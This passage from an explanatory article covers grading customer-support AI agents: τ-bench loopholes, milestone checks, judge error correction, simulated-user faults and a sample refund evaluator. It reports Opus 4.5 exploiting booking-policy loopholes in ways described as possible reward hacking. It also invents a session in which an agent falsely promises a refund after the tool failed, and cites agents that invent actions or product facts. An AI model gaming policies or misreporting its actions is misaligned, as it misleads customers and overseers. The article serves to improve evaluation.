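In the announcement, Anthropic presents the behaviour as creative problem solving, but adds that similar behaviour could count as reward hacking in other contexts. In the model's system card, a technical report, Anthropic writes that such routes conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. It also describes a second loophole there, in which Opus 4.5 cancelled a basic-economy booking and made a new one. Yet Yao and colleagues, in their own illustration of τ-bench, present cancelling and rebooking as the right response to a customer who wants to change such a ticket. Cao and colleagues even faulted Kimi for not mentioning the cabin upgrade when it told a customer that basic economy can't be modified.

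The airline would have to decide which reading is right, which it could do by making the policy more explicit. When Anthropic added wording to rule out every way to modify a booking, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. If the airline preferred to allow the upgrade, the task's author could record the changed booking as a second acceptable end state.

Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on the original version, but on the corrected one Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet 77.4%. The corrections also fixed other faults, so the loopholes account for an unknown part of the difference. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

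An agent can run into the same problem without using a loophole. In one of Cao and colleagues' sessions, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel a simulated customer's flight, change it or add insurance, then offered to book a new one. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. The session passed, but if the agent had made the booking, the database comparison would have failed it, even though the policy allows new bookings and the task's written assertions prohibited only changes to the old one.

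### Checking only the steps that matter

An evaluator can check parts of the path without prescribing all of it. *ToolSandbox* (2024) scores sessions with *milestones*, events that must happen, and *minefields*, events that must not. The milestones form a directed graph, where an arrow from one event to another means the first must come before the second. Two milestones can happen in either order if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. The score measures how closely the session matches the milestones, but is 0 if any minefield event occurs. The benchmark reports the number of turns separately, so a long session can still get full marks.

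For the kettle refund, the author could set two milestones: an identity check, then a refund of the right amount. The minefields would be a refund before the identity check and a second refund. All three acceptable routes in the earlier table would then get full marks, and both unacceptable ones would score 0.

This works only if the author chooses the events well. A milestone can still require a needless lookup, as in the ToolSandbox task that Chong and colleagues converted into grading notes, and a minefield catches only harm the author anticipated. The pass mark also matters. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a ToolSandbox session as successful if it scores above 0.55, so an agent can pass without fully matching the milestones. That may be acceptable for comparing agents, but not if a missed milestone is an identity check.

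For that reason, it is safer to make each step that a policy requires a separate pass/fail condition. Anthropic advises grading results, but its sample test for a refund agent checks the end state and also requires an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation. The agent can choose its other steps, within a limit of ten turns. The sample lists the required calls without specifying their order, so a developer would have to add a rule that the identity check comes first.

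Code can check an order like this by searching the transcript for forbidden pairs of calls. AgentPex extracts these pairs from the agent's instructions, along with a reason for each. Consent is harder to check with code because customers can agree in many ways, but a model can check for it by reading only the messages just before the change.

Tools can prevent some rule breaches, so the evaluator doesn't need to check for them. For example, the booking tools in τ-bench reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules depend on the agent's judgement. The agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for, for instance, and enter the number.

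Developers also have to decide how much each breach should count. Cao and colleagues disqualify a session for any of the six faults, and acknowledge that this treats minor and serious faults alike. AgentPex caps the total score at the lowest score on any critical check, so high scores on other checks can't offset a serious failure. The Universal Verifier reports a separate process score, so the path doesn't affect the verdict.

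Rabanser and colleagues take severity into account with the formula

safety = 1 − (share of sessions with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. If 10 sessions in 100 contain a minor violation, safety is 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. If a single session contains a serious one, such as a deleted database, safety is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, which is higher. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, and they treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. As the example shows, the safety score can hide them too, so a team should also look at its worst sessions individually.

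## How much do evaluator errors distort a reported success rate?

Any evaluator will misjudge some sessions, however the team defines success. False passes raise the reported success rate and false fails lower it. A team that knows roughly how often its evaluator makes each mistake can calculate the distortion and sometimes correct it.

### Recall divided by precision

Suppose an evaluator correctly passes *a* sessions, wrongly passes *b* and wrongly fails *c*. It reports *a* + *b* successes, but there were really *a* + *c*. Precision is *a* / (*a* + *b*) and recall is *a* / (*a* + *c*), so

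reported rate / true rate = (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *c*) = recall / precision.

An evaluator's reported success rate equals the true rate multiplied by its recall and divided by its precision. In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues measured a recall of 55.9% and a precision of 83.8% for the official fixed rules, which therefore reported 0.67 times the true success rate. The most precise model judge had a recall of 83.1% and a precision of 69.8%, so it reported 1.19 times the true rate. If experts find that an agent succeeded in 30% of sessions, rules with the same recall and precision would report about 20%, and a judge with the same recall and precision would report about 36%.

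An evaluator can have a ratio of 1 and still be inaccurate, because its false positives and false negatives may cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. Errors that cancel out have little effect on an average, but they still mislead a developer who uses the individual verdicts to find failed sessions.

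### Why the distortion depends on the agent's success rate

It would be a mistake to divide every score from that judge by 1.19. Precision depends on how many sessions succeed, so the ratio changes when the agent improves. Recall and the false-pass rate, the share of failed sessions that the evaluator passes, are usually better figures to carry over to another agent. With *t* for the true success rate, *r* for the reported rate, *R* for recall and *f* for the false-pass rate,

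*r* = *t* × *R* + (1 − *t*) × *f*.

The first term counts the successes that the evaluator passes, and the second counts the failures that it wrongly passes. For example, Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o judge has a recall of about 0.83 and a false-pass rate of about 0.15.

| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21.8% |
| 30% | 35.4% |
| 47% | 47.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 76.2% |

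This judge overstates the success rate of agents whose true rate is below 47% and understates it for agents above that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the formula for this crossover point, *f* / (*f* + 1 − *R*), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Even a lenient judge can therefore understate the success rate of a very good agent, because there are few failures for it to pass by mistake and many successes for it to wrongly reject.

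The judge's errors also shrink the measured difference between agents. A true improvement of 10 points appears as 10 × (*R* − *f*), or 6.8 points. To detect this smaller difference with the same confidence, a team needs about 2.2 times as many sessions (1 / 0.68²).

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*R* − *f*).

For a reported rate of 35.4%, the corrected rate is (0.354 − 0.15) / (0.83 − 0.15) = 30%, which matches the true rate. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges.

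A team doesn't know *R* and *f* exactly. It has to estimate them from a *calibration set*, a sample of sessions that both people and the judge have scored. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval includes this uncertainty. If the judge scores *n* sessions, and the calibration set contains *m*₁ successes and *m*₀ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*r*(1 − *r*) / *n* + (1 − *t*)² *f*(1 − *f*) / *m*₀ + *t*² *R*(1 − *R*) / *m*₁] / (*R* − *f*)².

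A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. The division by (*R* − *f*)² matters most, because if a judge passes failed sessions almost as often as successful ones, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the estimates become very large.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which uses the same labels. PPI measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the human one on the calibration set, then subtracts the excess from the judge's pass rate on the other sessions. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the success rate in the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's scores, giving them more weight when they are more informative.

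Suppose the judge above scores 1,000 sessions, and people label a random sample of 200 other sessions and find 60 successes and 140 failures. The table applies the published variance formulas to this example, with a true success rate of 30%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 35.4% | ± 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 30% | ± 8.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 30% | ± 6.4 points |
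| PPI | 30% | ± 6.2 points |
| PPI++ | 30% | ± 5.1 points |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes the bias but is less precise than using the 200 human labels alone. PPI++ is the only method here that gains much from the judge's 1,000 verdicts. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

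The older Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the calibration set comes from a different set of tasks. Suppose the team reuses labels from easier tasks, on which the agent succeeded 60% of the time. The judge's pass rate on those tasks was 55.8%, which is 4.2 points too low, so PPI would add 4.2 points to the new score and give 39.6%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 30% if the judge's recall and false-pass rate were the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

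### How many human labels are enough?

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that example reports a success rate of 30% and also passes 30% of failures, so the corrected rate is zero. The interval is unusually short because the part below zero is cut off. For the judge with a recall of 0.83 and a false-pass rate of 0.15, getting an interval of the same width at a true success rate of 30% would take about 500 labels, split equally between successes and failures, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of sessions. About 320 randomly chosen human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

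Lee and colleagues also work out when the corrected judge beats human labels alone. If it recognises successes and failures equally well, it must be right at least 85% of the time on each, and then it wins only for success rates near 50%. None of seven judges met their condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparison is easier for the judge.

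It also matters which sessions people label. In the example above, uncertainty about the false-pass rate accounts for half the variance, so extra labels on failed sessions help most. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten failed and ten successful sessions, then using the judge's error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels. A team can't be certain which sessions failed until it labels them, so it can only approximate the best split.

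The correction is unreliable when there are very few labels of one type. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for titles outside one of its catalogues, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but an equally poor estimate between 0% and 100% would look like a normal result.

### When errors change the ranking

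If an evaluator has the same recall and false-pass rate for every agent, its errors shrink the differences between the agents' reported success rates but don't change the agents' expected order. It can systematically reverse a ranking only if its error rates differ between agents. Lù and colleagues' results include such reversals.

| Evaluator | GPT-4o, WebArena | Qwen2.5-VL, WebArena | GPT-4o, all five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL, all five benchmarks |
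|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 42.3% | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.3% |
| Fixed rules | 25.6% | 29.5% | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o judge | 50.0% | 52.6% | 35.3% | 31.7% |

On WebArena, the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but both the rules and the judge put Qwen2.5-VL first. The percentages fit 78 tasks per agent. If that count is right, GPT-4o led by seven sessions according to the experts, while Qwen2.5-VL led by three according to the rules and two according to the judge. A seven-session gap is too small to establish which agent is better in general. But the evaluators and the experts scored the same sessions, so a different sample of tasks can't explain the disagreement.

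Across all five benchmarks, the experts scored GPT-4o 9.0 points above Qwen2.5-VL. The judge also ranked GPT-4o first, but by only 3.6 points, while the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL first. The rules reported 52% of GPT-4o's expert-assessed success rate and 87% of Qwen2.5-VL's, so no single correction factor would have fixed both scores. The judge overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 42% and GPT-4o by 13%. A preference for its own model can't explain this difference, because the judge was itself GPT-4o.

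Correcting both agents' scores with one shared calibration set can make a wrong ranking look more certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from an exam-style benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration set widened that false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

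The correction failed because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Its recall minus its false-pass rate was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, where 0 means that the judge can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. These were exam answers rather than agent sessions, but the same problem could easily affect agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that judges accepted more of the failed patches from stronger coding agents than from weaker ones.

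Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model and publishing them with confidence intervals. If the rates clearly differ, applying the same correction to every model isn't justified. If the judge is poor for any model, the team should make a weaker claim rather than look for a correction formula that gives a convenient answer.

Sometimes a study has no labels for one of the groups it compares. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of points from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On the calibration set, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The study then used these error rates to correct its estimates for a much larger set, which included pairs from two human reviewers. The calibration set contained no such pairs, and the paper describes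 the assumption that the error rates carry over as plausible but untested.

### Success in all of *k* attempts

Evaluator errors have a larger effect on pass^k, the chance of success in all of *k* independent attempts. Yao and colleagues, who introduced the measure with τ-bench, estimate it for each task and average the results. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

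C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts and *k* = 4, it is 15 / 70, or 21%.

The calculation must be done task by task. GPT-4o passed about 61% of single attempts in τ-bench's retail domain and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable or incapable on others.

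Suppose the agent is perfect, but the evaluator wrongly fails 10% of its sessions at random. The chance that all eight attempts at a task pass is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If instead a tenth of the tasks have wrong reference answers, those tasks fail every time and the others pass every time, so 90% of tasks pass all eight attempts.

| Source of the errors | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
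| 10% of sessions fail at random | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 10% of tasks have a wrong reference answer | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The two evaluators can't be told apart on single attempts. Over eight attempts, the random errors make a perfect agent look unreliable, while the wrong reference answers make it look reliable but unable to do some tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues report results that fit this distinction. They ran agents on all 50 of τ-bench's original airline tasks and on the 26 without known errors. Accuracy was substantially higher on the 26, but consistency didn't reliably improve. Their measure of consistency averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. A task the agent always fails scores 1, the same as a task it always passes, so a wrong reference answer doesn't necessarily lower the measure. If an evaluator wrongly failed a random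 10% of a perfect agent's runs, the agent would score about 0.64.

Fixed rules can also produce errors that look random, because the agent's wording varies between attempts. If the agent writes "$41.64" in seven sessions and "about $42" in the eighth, a string check fails only the eighth. A team can find some of these errors by reading the failed sessions of tasks that usually pass. It can measure how much a model judge's own variation contributes by having the judge score the same transcripts again.

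False passes inflate pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the evaluator passed 5% of sessions at random, an agent that never succeeds would have a reported pass@8 of 34% (1 − 0.95⁸).

### Errors by the simulated user

An evaluator can correctly mark a session as failed and still misrepresent the agent, because the simulated user may have caused the failure. Barres and colleagues had two annotators check each of 200 τ²-bench conversations for mistakes by the simulated user. They classed a mistake as critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example when the simulated user made a request that contradicted the user's goal.

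| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 16% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rates in telecom to the simulated phone, which constrains what the user can do and report. The lower overall error rate is better evidence for this explanation than the difference in critical errors, which occurred in only six retail conversations and three telecom conversations.

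A critical error rate of 12% limits a perfect agent to about 88% on single attempts. If the errors are independent across attempts, its pass^8 would be 36% (0.88⁸), compared with 61% (0.94⁸) at the telecom error rate of 6%. The decline would be smaller if the errors clustered in a few tasks with confusing instructions.

The same figures give a rough correction for an agent's score. GPT-4.1 passed 74% of retail attempts. If none of the 12% with critical user errors passed, it passed about 84% of the others (0.74 / 0.88). In telecom, the same calculation raises its score only from 34% to 36%, so user errors explain very little of its low score.

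A simulated user can also make the task too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of sessions with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

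The simulators tended to give complete information at once and stay polite. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A person might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah," and leave the agent to ask for the rest, while a simulator would give the full name, email address, order number and date.

Part of the 14-point gap may have arisen because participants, who were playing a role from written instructions, misread or forgot details. Such mistakes would lower the agent's score for reasons unrelated to realism. The four simulators trained to imitate users or human conversation also produced scores below the human figure, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to poor instruction-following rather than greater realism, so a lower score does not prove that a simulator is better. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers also told a simulator to behave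 more like the people in the study. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people declined.

The participants considered 70.6% of τ-bench's failed sessions successful, and 33% of its passed sessions unsuccessful or only partly successful. Applied to the benchmark's 63.6% success rate, these figures imply that people would report a rate of about 68%. The two rates are close, but the participants and the benchmark would agree on only 53% of sessions, about what would be expected by chance.

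The participants may have been wrong, since they saw the conversation but not the database and could have believed a false claim that the task was complete. Some of the 33% may also be correct refusals, because the survey had a separate "no" answer for requests that the policy forbids.

### Separating the user's faults from the agent's

To isolate the simulated user's effect, Barres and colleagues ran a variant of the telecom tasks without one. The agent received a written description of the problem and controlled every tool, including those on the customer's phone. Success rates were lower when the agent had to work through a simulated user, by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. Critical user errors occurred in about 6% of telecom conversations, so they probably account for no more than a third of either drop. Most of the rest comes from the difficulty of guiding another person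 through the repair.

A team can also test the same agent with different simulators. If its score changes by ten points, a five-point difference between two agents tested with different simulators could come from the simulators alone. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. The team should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

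Evaluators can also check the user's messages as well as the agent's. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a user simulator that keeps an explicit list of the user's unfinished goals and updates it before writing each message. A model judge checked whether the simulated user had followed its instructions. With existing simulators, 48% to 61% of the agent's successes came from sessions in which the user had broken at least one rule, for example by revealing information too early. With ARGUS, the share was 34%.

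Zheng and colleagues call these "illusory successes", which is too strong. A user who reveals an order number early makes the task easier, but the agent might have succeeded anyway. Qwen3-235B also served as both the agent and the judge. The percentages are best read as the share of successes that need to be checked again.

One proposal is to score agents only on sessions in which the simulated user met every criterion. This removes failures that the user caused and successes that the user made too easy. But it can favour a poor agent, because an agent's confusing questions may lead the simulated user to make mistakes, and the filter would then discard sessions in which the agent was partly to blame. A team that uses the filter should publish how many sessions it removed for each agent and rerun those tasks, so that every agent still faces the same set of tasks.

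## Which evaluator should judge which part of a session?

A refund conversation can go wrong in the payment records, in the order of the agent's steps or in what the agent tells the customer. No single evaluator is best at finding all of these faults, so a team should list what a successful session requires and choose an evaluator for each requirement.

### Four questions about each requirement

1. *Can the evaluator read the answer from the end state?* If the records show whether the agent met the requirement, write a fixed rule. If only the tool log shows it, as with the order of two steps, write a rule that searches the log.
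2. *Must a value be exact?* Let code compare amounts, dates and account numbers.
3. *Can the task's author list the acceptable results?* If there are only a few, record them all and let code accept any of them. If there are too many to list but one condition covers them, give that condition to a goal judge. If the quality comes in degrees, as tone does, use a rubric.
4. *Which costs more, a false pass or a false fail?* The answer determines how sure the evaluator must be before it passes a session, and when a person should decide instead.

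The last question has a simple arithmetical form. Suppose a judge puts the probability that the agent met a requirement at *p*. Passing the session has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false pass), and failing it has an expected cost of *p* × (cost of a false fail). Passing is therefore cheaper only when

*p* > cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail).

If missing a skipped identity check is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should pass a session only when *p*, the probability that the agent did the check, is above 0.9. The team can send less certain cases to a person.

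This works only if the probabilities are trustworthy. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested nine "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of answers and report a probability for each. On yes/no questions about calls, such as whether the agent verified the caller's identity, three of the models were right 91% to 96% of the time when they reported a probability of at least 0.9. But eight of the nine chose "none of these" for only 6% to 27% of the customer requests that matched no listed category. A team that lets its judge answer "unknown" should therefore test whether the judge uses that answer.

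A requirement that seems to need a model judge can often be split so that code checks part of it. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) tested whether shopping agents told customers the truth. A model first extracts each claim from the agent's messages. Code then checks claims about actions against the tool log, and claims about prices, stock and totals against the catalogue and the cart. Only claims about a product's qualities go to a model judge. In one session the agent filled the cart correctly but described some liquorice as "slightly crunchy", while the catalogue called it chewy. Separate checks also showed what to fix, because two of the eight agents invented product qualities about four times as often as the others but were no worse with numbers.

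### A refund evaluator, check by check

Anthropic's sample refund test, described earlier, combines record checks, required tool calls, a rubric and a limit of ten turns. It is an illustration and doesn't specify the order of the calls, the exact refund or which checks a session must pass.

The version below fills those gaps for an invented case. A customer's $64 kettle arrived broken and she wants her money back. The shop's policy lets the agent refund up to $100 after verifying the customer's identity.

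| Check | Evidence | Who checks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is one processed refund of $64.00, for the right order and card | Payment records | Code | Must pass |
| No refund exceeds $100 | Payment records | Code | Must pass |
| The ticket's status is "resolved" | Ticket system | Code | Must pass |
| No other record changed | Whole database | Code | Must pass |
| The identity check came before any payment | Tool log | Code | Must pass |
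| The customer's goal was met | Transcript and records | Model | Must pass |
| The agent's statements were true | Transcript and records | Model | Must pass |
| The agent explained the refund and when it will arrive | Messages | Model | 2 points |
| The agent relied on the policy it had looked up | Messages and tool results | Model | 1 point |
| The agent acknowledged the customer's trouble | Messages | Model | 1 point |
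| The session took no more than ten turns | Transcript | Code | 1 point |

The evaluator returns a verdict and a separate quality score out of 5. The verdict depends only on the seven checks marked "must pass". Exceeding ten turns lowers the quality score by one point but doesn't fail the session, because the customer still gets the refund. Anthropic's sample also requires a `send_confirmation` call. This version leaves it out because the agent can give the customer the same information in its last message.

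The identity check needs the tool log because the payment record looks the same whether or not the agent verified the customer. Mohammadi built the refund tool in his simulated support desk to pay out even if the agent had skipped the eligibility check, as he expects a real payment system would. For the kettle refund, code finds each `process_refund` call and looks for an earlier `verify_identity` call that succeeded for the order's owner. Checking the $100 limit is redundant here because the refund must be exactly $64.00, but it is useful in live sessions where nobody has recorded the right amount.

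The goal judge receives the transcript, the refund record, the ticket and an instruction such as "The customer wants her money back for a kettle that arrived broken. Decide whether she has the refund or will get it without doing anything more. Quote your evidence and answer yes, no or unknown." If the answer is unknown, the case goes to a person.

A separate judge call checks whether the agent's statements were true, because Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed most of the invented promises in otherwise correct sessions. This separate judge lists everything the agent said it had done or would do, and names the tool result or record that supports each item. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) instructs its judge to raise a similar flag only if the agent claimed an action without an earlier successful tool call.

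Code then combines the answers, so no model decides the overall verdict. Laskar and colleagues do the same with support sessions. A session passes if the judge finds no invented action, gives at least 4 out of 5 for following the workflow, and classifies the session as a success, an appropriate transfer to a person or a correctly recognised out-of-scope request.

### Three sessions through the evaluator

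In the first invented session, the agent verifies the customer, refunds $64.00, says the money will arrive within five days and closes the ticket. In the polite failure, the refund tool returns an error, but the agent apologises warmly, says the $64.00 will arrive within five days and marks the ticket as resolved. In the curt success, the agent issues the right refund but takes 14 turns and ends with the message "Done per policy."

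| Check | Clean success | Polite failure | Curt success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $64.00 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| $100 limit | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ticket resolved | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No other change | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Identity check before payment | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Goal met | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Statements true | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **Verdict** | **Pass** | **Fail** | **Pass** |
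| Explanation (2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Use of policy (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Acknowledgement (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten turns (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Quality score** | **5/5** | **5/5** | **1/5** |

The polite failure has the same quality score as the clean success because its only faults concern the money and whether the agent's statements were true. If the team averaged all the checks, the polite failure and the curt success would each pass 8 of 11 and score 0.73. The ticket check doesn't help either, because the agent set the ticket's status itself.

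The refund record and the goal judge will usually agree in this test, and a disagreement is a good reason to read the transcript. For example, the customer may have decided during the conversation that she preferred a replacement. The refund would then match the author's reference but not her wishes.

The result of every check also has to reach the code that produces the verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders in Singapore. Its judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. In 125 of 220 generated conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described a fault in the cart or in how the agent handled the customer's confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice.

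None of the 125 notes blocked a release, because the release check didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a coded assertion. In an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 distinct defects and the release check found none. The rubric needed categories for the cart and for consent, and the release check needed to use them. A better model alone would not have been enough, because the judge had already identified many of the faults.

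### Testing the evaluator before relying on it

A developer can start with scripted sessions, which need no human labels. One script should act as a reference solution, making the correct calls and sending a good closing message. It should pass every check, and if it fails, either the task or a check is wrong. An agent that does nothing should fail, even in a companion task where the policy forbids the refund. In τ-bench, a do-nothing agent passed tasks of this kind. Anthropic advises testing both kinds of case, here refunds the agent should grant and refunds it should refuse, since an agent tested only on the first kind may learn to grant every refund.

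The developer can then make one change at a time to the reference solution, such as paying before the identity check, paying twice or promising a free gift. Each altered session should fail for the expected reason, and the unaltered one should still pass. Mohammadi's results show why the unaltered session is necessary. A small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 297 of 300 faulty sessions, but it also flagged all 100 clean ones.

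Scripted faults are tidier than real ones, so two people should also label a sample of ordinary sessions, working independently with the policy and the records in front of them. Anthropic's test of a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If one labeller fails a kettle session because the agent didn't refund the $5 delivery charge and the other passes it, the task is unclear and the judge is not at fault. The team has to decide whether refunds include delivery, write that into the task and have both people label the affected sessions again.

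Projects settle the remaining disagreements in different ways. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), when three annotators disagreed strongly about a conversation, a senior fourth annotator decided it rather than a majority vote. *SkillForge* (2026), on technical support for cloud services, reports that its judge agreed more than 90% of the time with the consensus of two experts, but this doesn't show how often the experts disagreed at first.

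The people and the judge must also answer the same question. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), the labels came from a support quality team that could see live company records, while the judge assessed answers on the evidence available to the agent. Kappa was 0.378, and it rose to 0.619 after the researchers changed 110 labels to match the judge's rubric and remove errors caused by the labelling interface. The judge's verdicts had not changed, so some of the original disagreement came from mismatched definitions. But changing labels to fit the judge's rubric can hide real errors, so it is safer to agree on definitions before anyone sees the judge's verdicts.

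The team should then split the labelled sessions into two parts, using one to adjust the judge's instructions and the other to measure its errors. All sessions from the same task should go in the same part, or the judge's instructions may be tailored to tasks that reappear in the test. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026) uses this split, calibrating its rubric on a development set. On the test set, human labels are the main measure and the judge is only a cross-check. The team can also use the error rates from the test part to correct its reported success rate.

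Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean sessions, but with a test that small, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of live sessions contained a fault, between 55% and 100% of the sessions it flagged would be faulty. A team that plans to act on every flag needs to test the judge on many more clean sessions.

A judge's validation also goes out of date. Two months after first running a judge that saw only the request and the reply, Mohammadi reran it with the same model and judging task, but on a newer version of the software that runs the model. It gave the same decision on only 289 of 400 sessions, while the step-checking judge did so on 392. A team should therefore keep its labelled sessions and rerun the judging on them after any change to the judge's model, instructions or software.

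### Judging sessions with real customers

Several checks from the refund evaluator still work in live sessions, which have no reference answer and often no stated goal. Code can check that the agent verified the customer before any payment, that no refund exceeded $100 or the price paid, and that no order was refunded twice. When the agent says it has issued a refund, code can also check that claim against the payment records.

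However, general rules miss many failures. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, used rules that search tool results for signs of trouble, such as error messages. The rules flagged only 9 of 29 failed sessions from a τ-bench-style shop. In one session, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the agent cancelled the whole order. The tool worked normally, so there was no error to find. A single call to GPT-5-mini, given a shortened transcript with the suspicious steps marked, flagged 26 of the 29. All the sessions had failed, so these figures don't show how often either method raises false alarms.

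Current monitoring tools mostly use a model to judge the conversation. Databricks' *Evaluate conversations* describes two built-in judges. `ConversationCompleteness` checks whether the agent answered all the user's questions by the end, and `UserFrustration` checks whether the user became frustrated and whether the agent resolved it. Neither needs a reference answer. Databricks labels conversation evaluation experimental.

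These judges could easily pass the polite failure, because the customer has an answer to her question and won't be frustrated until the money fails to arrive. A developer can write a custom judge that reads the whole conversation, but a separate check still has to compare the agent's claims with the payment system's records.

The monitoring settings also affect the verdict. Developers can choose what share of traffic each judge scores and can use up to 20 scorers per project, according to Databricks' *Set up production monitoring*. In Microsoft's *監控生產環境中的生成式人工智慧應用程式*, a Chinese-language guide to the same tool, a conversation counts as finished after five minutes without activity. If a customer returns after ten minutes to say that the refund page shows an error, the judge will already have run. Developers can lengthen the delay, which seems wise for refunds.

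Datadog, another monitoring service, lets developers write their own judges. At session scope, the judge receives every recorded step of a user's session in a single prompt, including tool calls. It can therefore detect a failed refund call that might not be apparent from the closing message. But the prompt grows with the session, and judges tend to become less accurate on very long inputs.

For live sessions, it helps to judge what happened to the customer separately from whether the agent was at fault. The judge in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* labels each session a success, a partial success, a failure, an appropriate transfer or a request that the agent rightly said it couldn't resolve. It assesses the agent only on information the agent could see. This is fair to the agent, but if a bank rejects a refund after the session, only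 later records can show that the customer didn't get the money.

Evidence from after the conversation can fill this gap, though each source has its own weakness.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records a week later | Whether the money arrived | A payment can be correct under the wrong policy |
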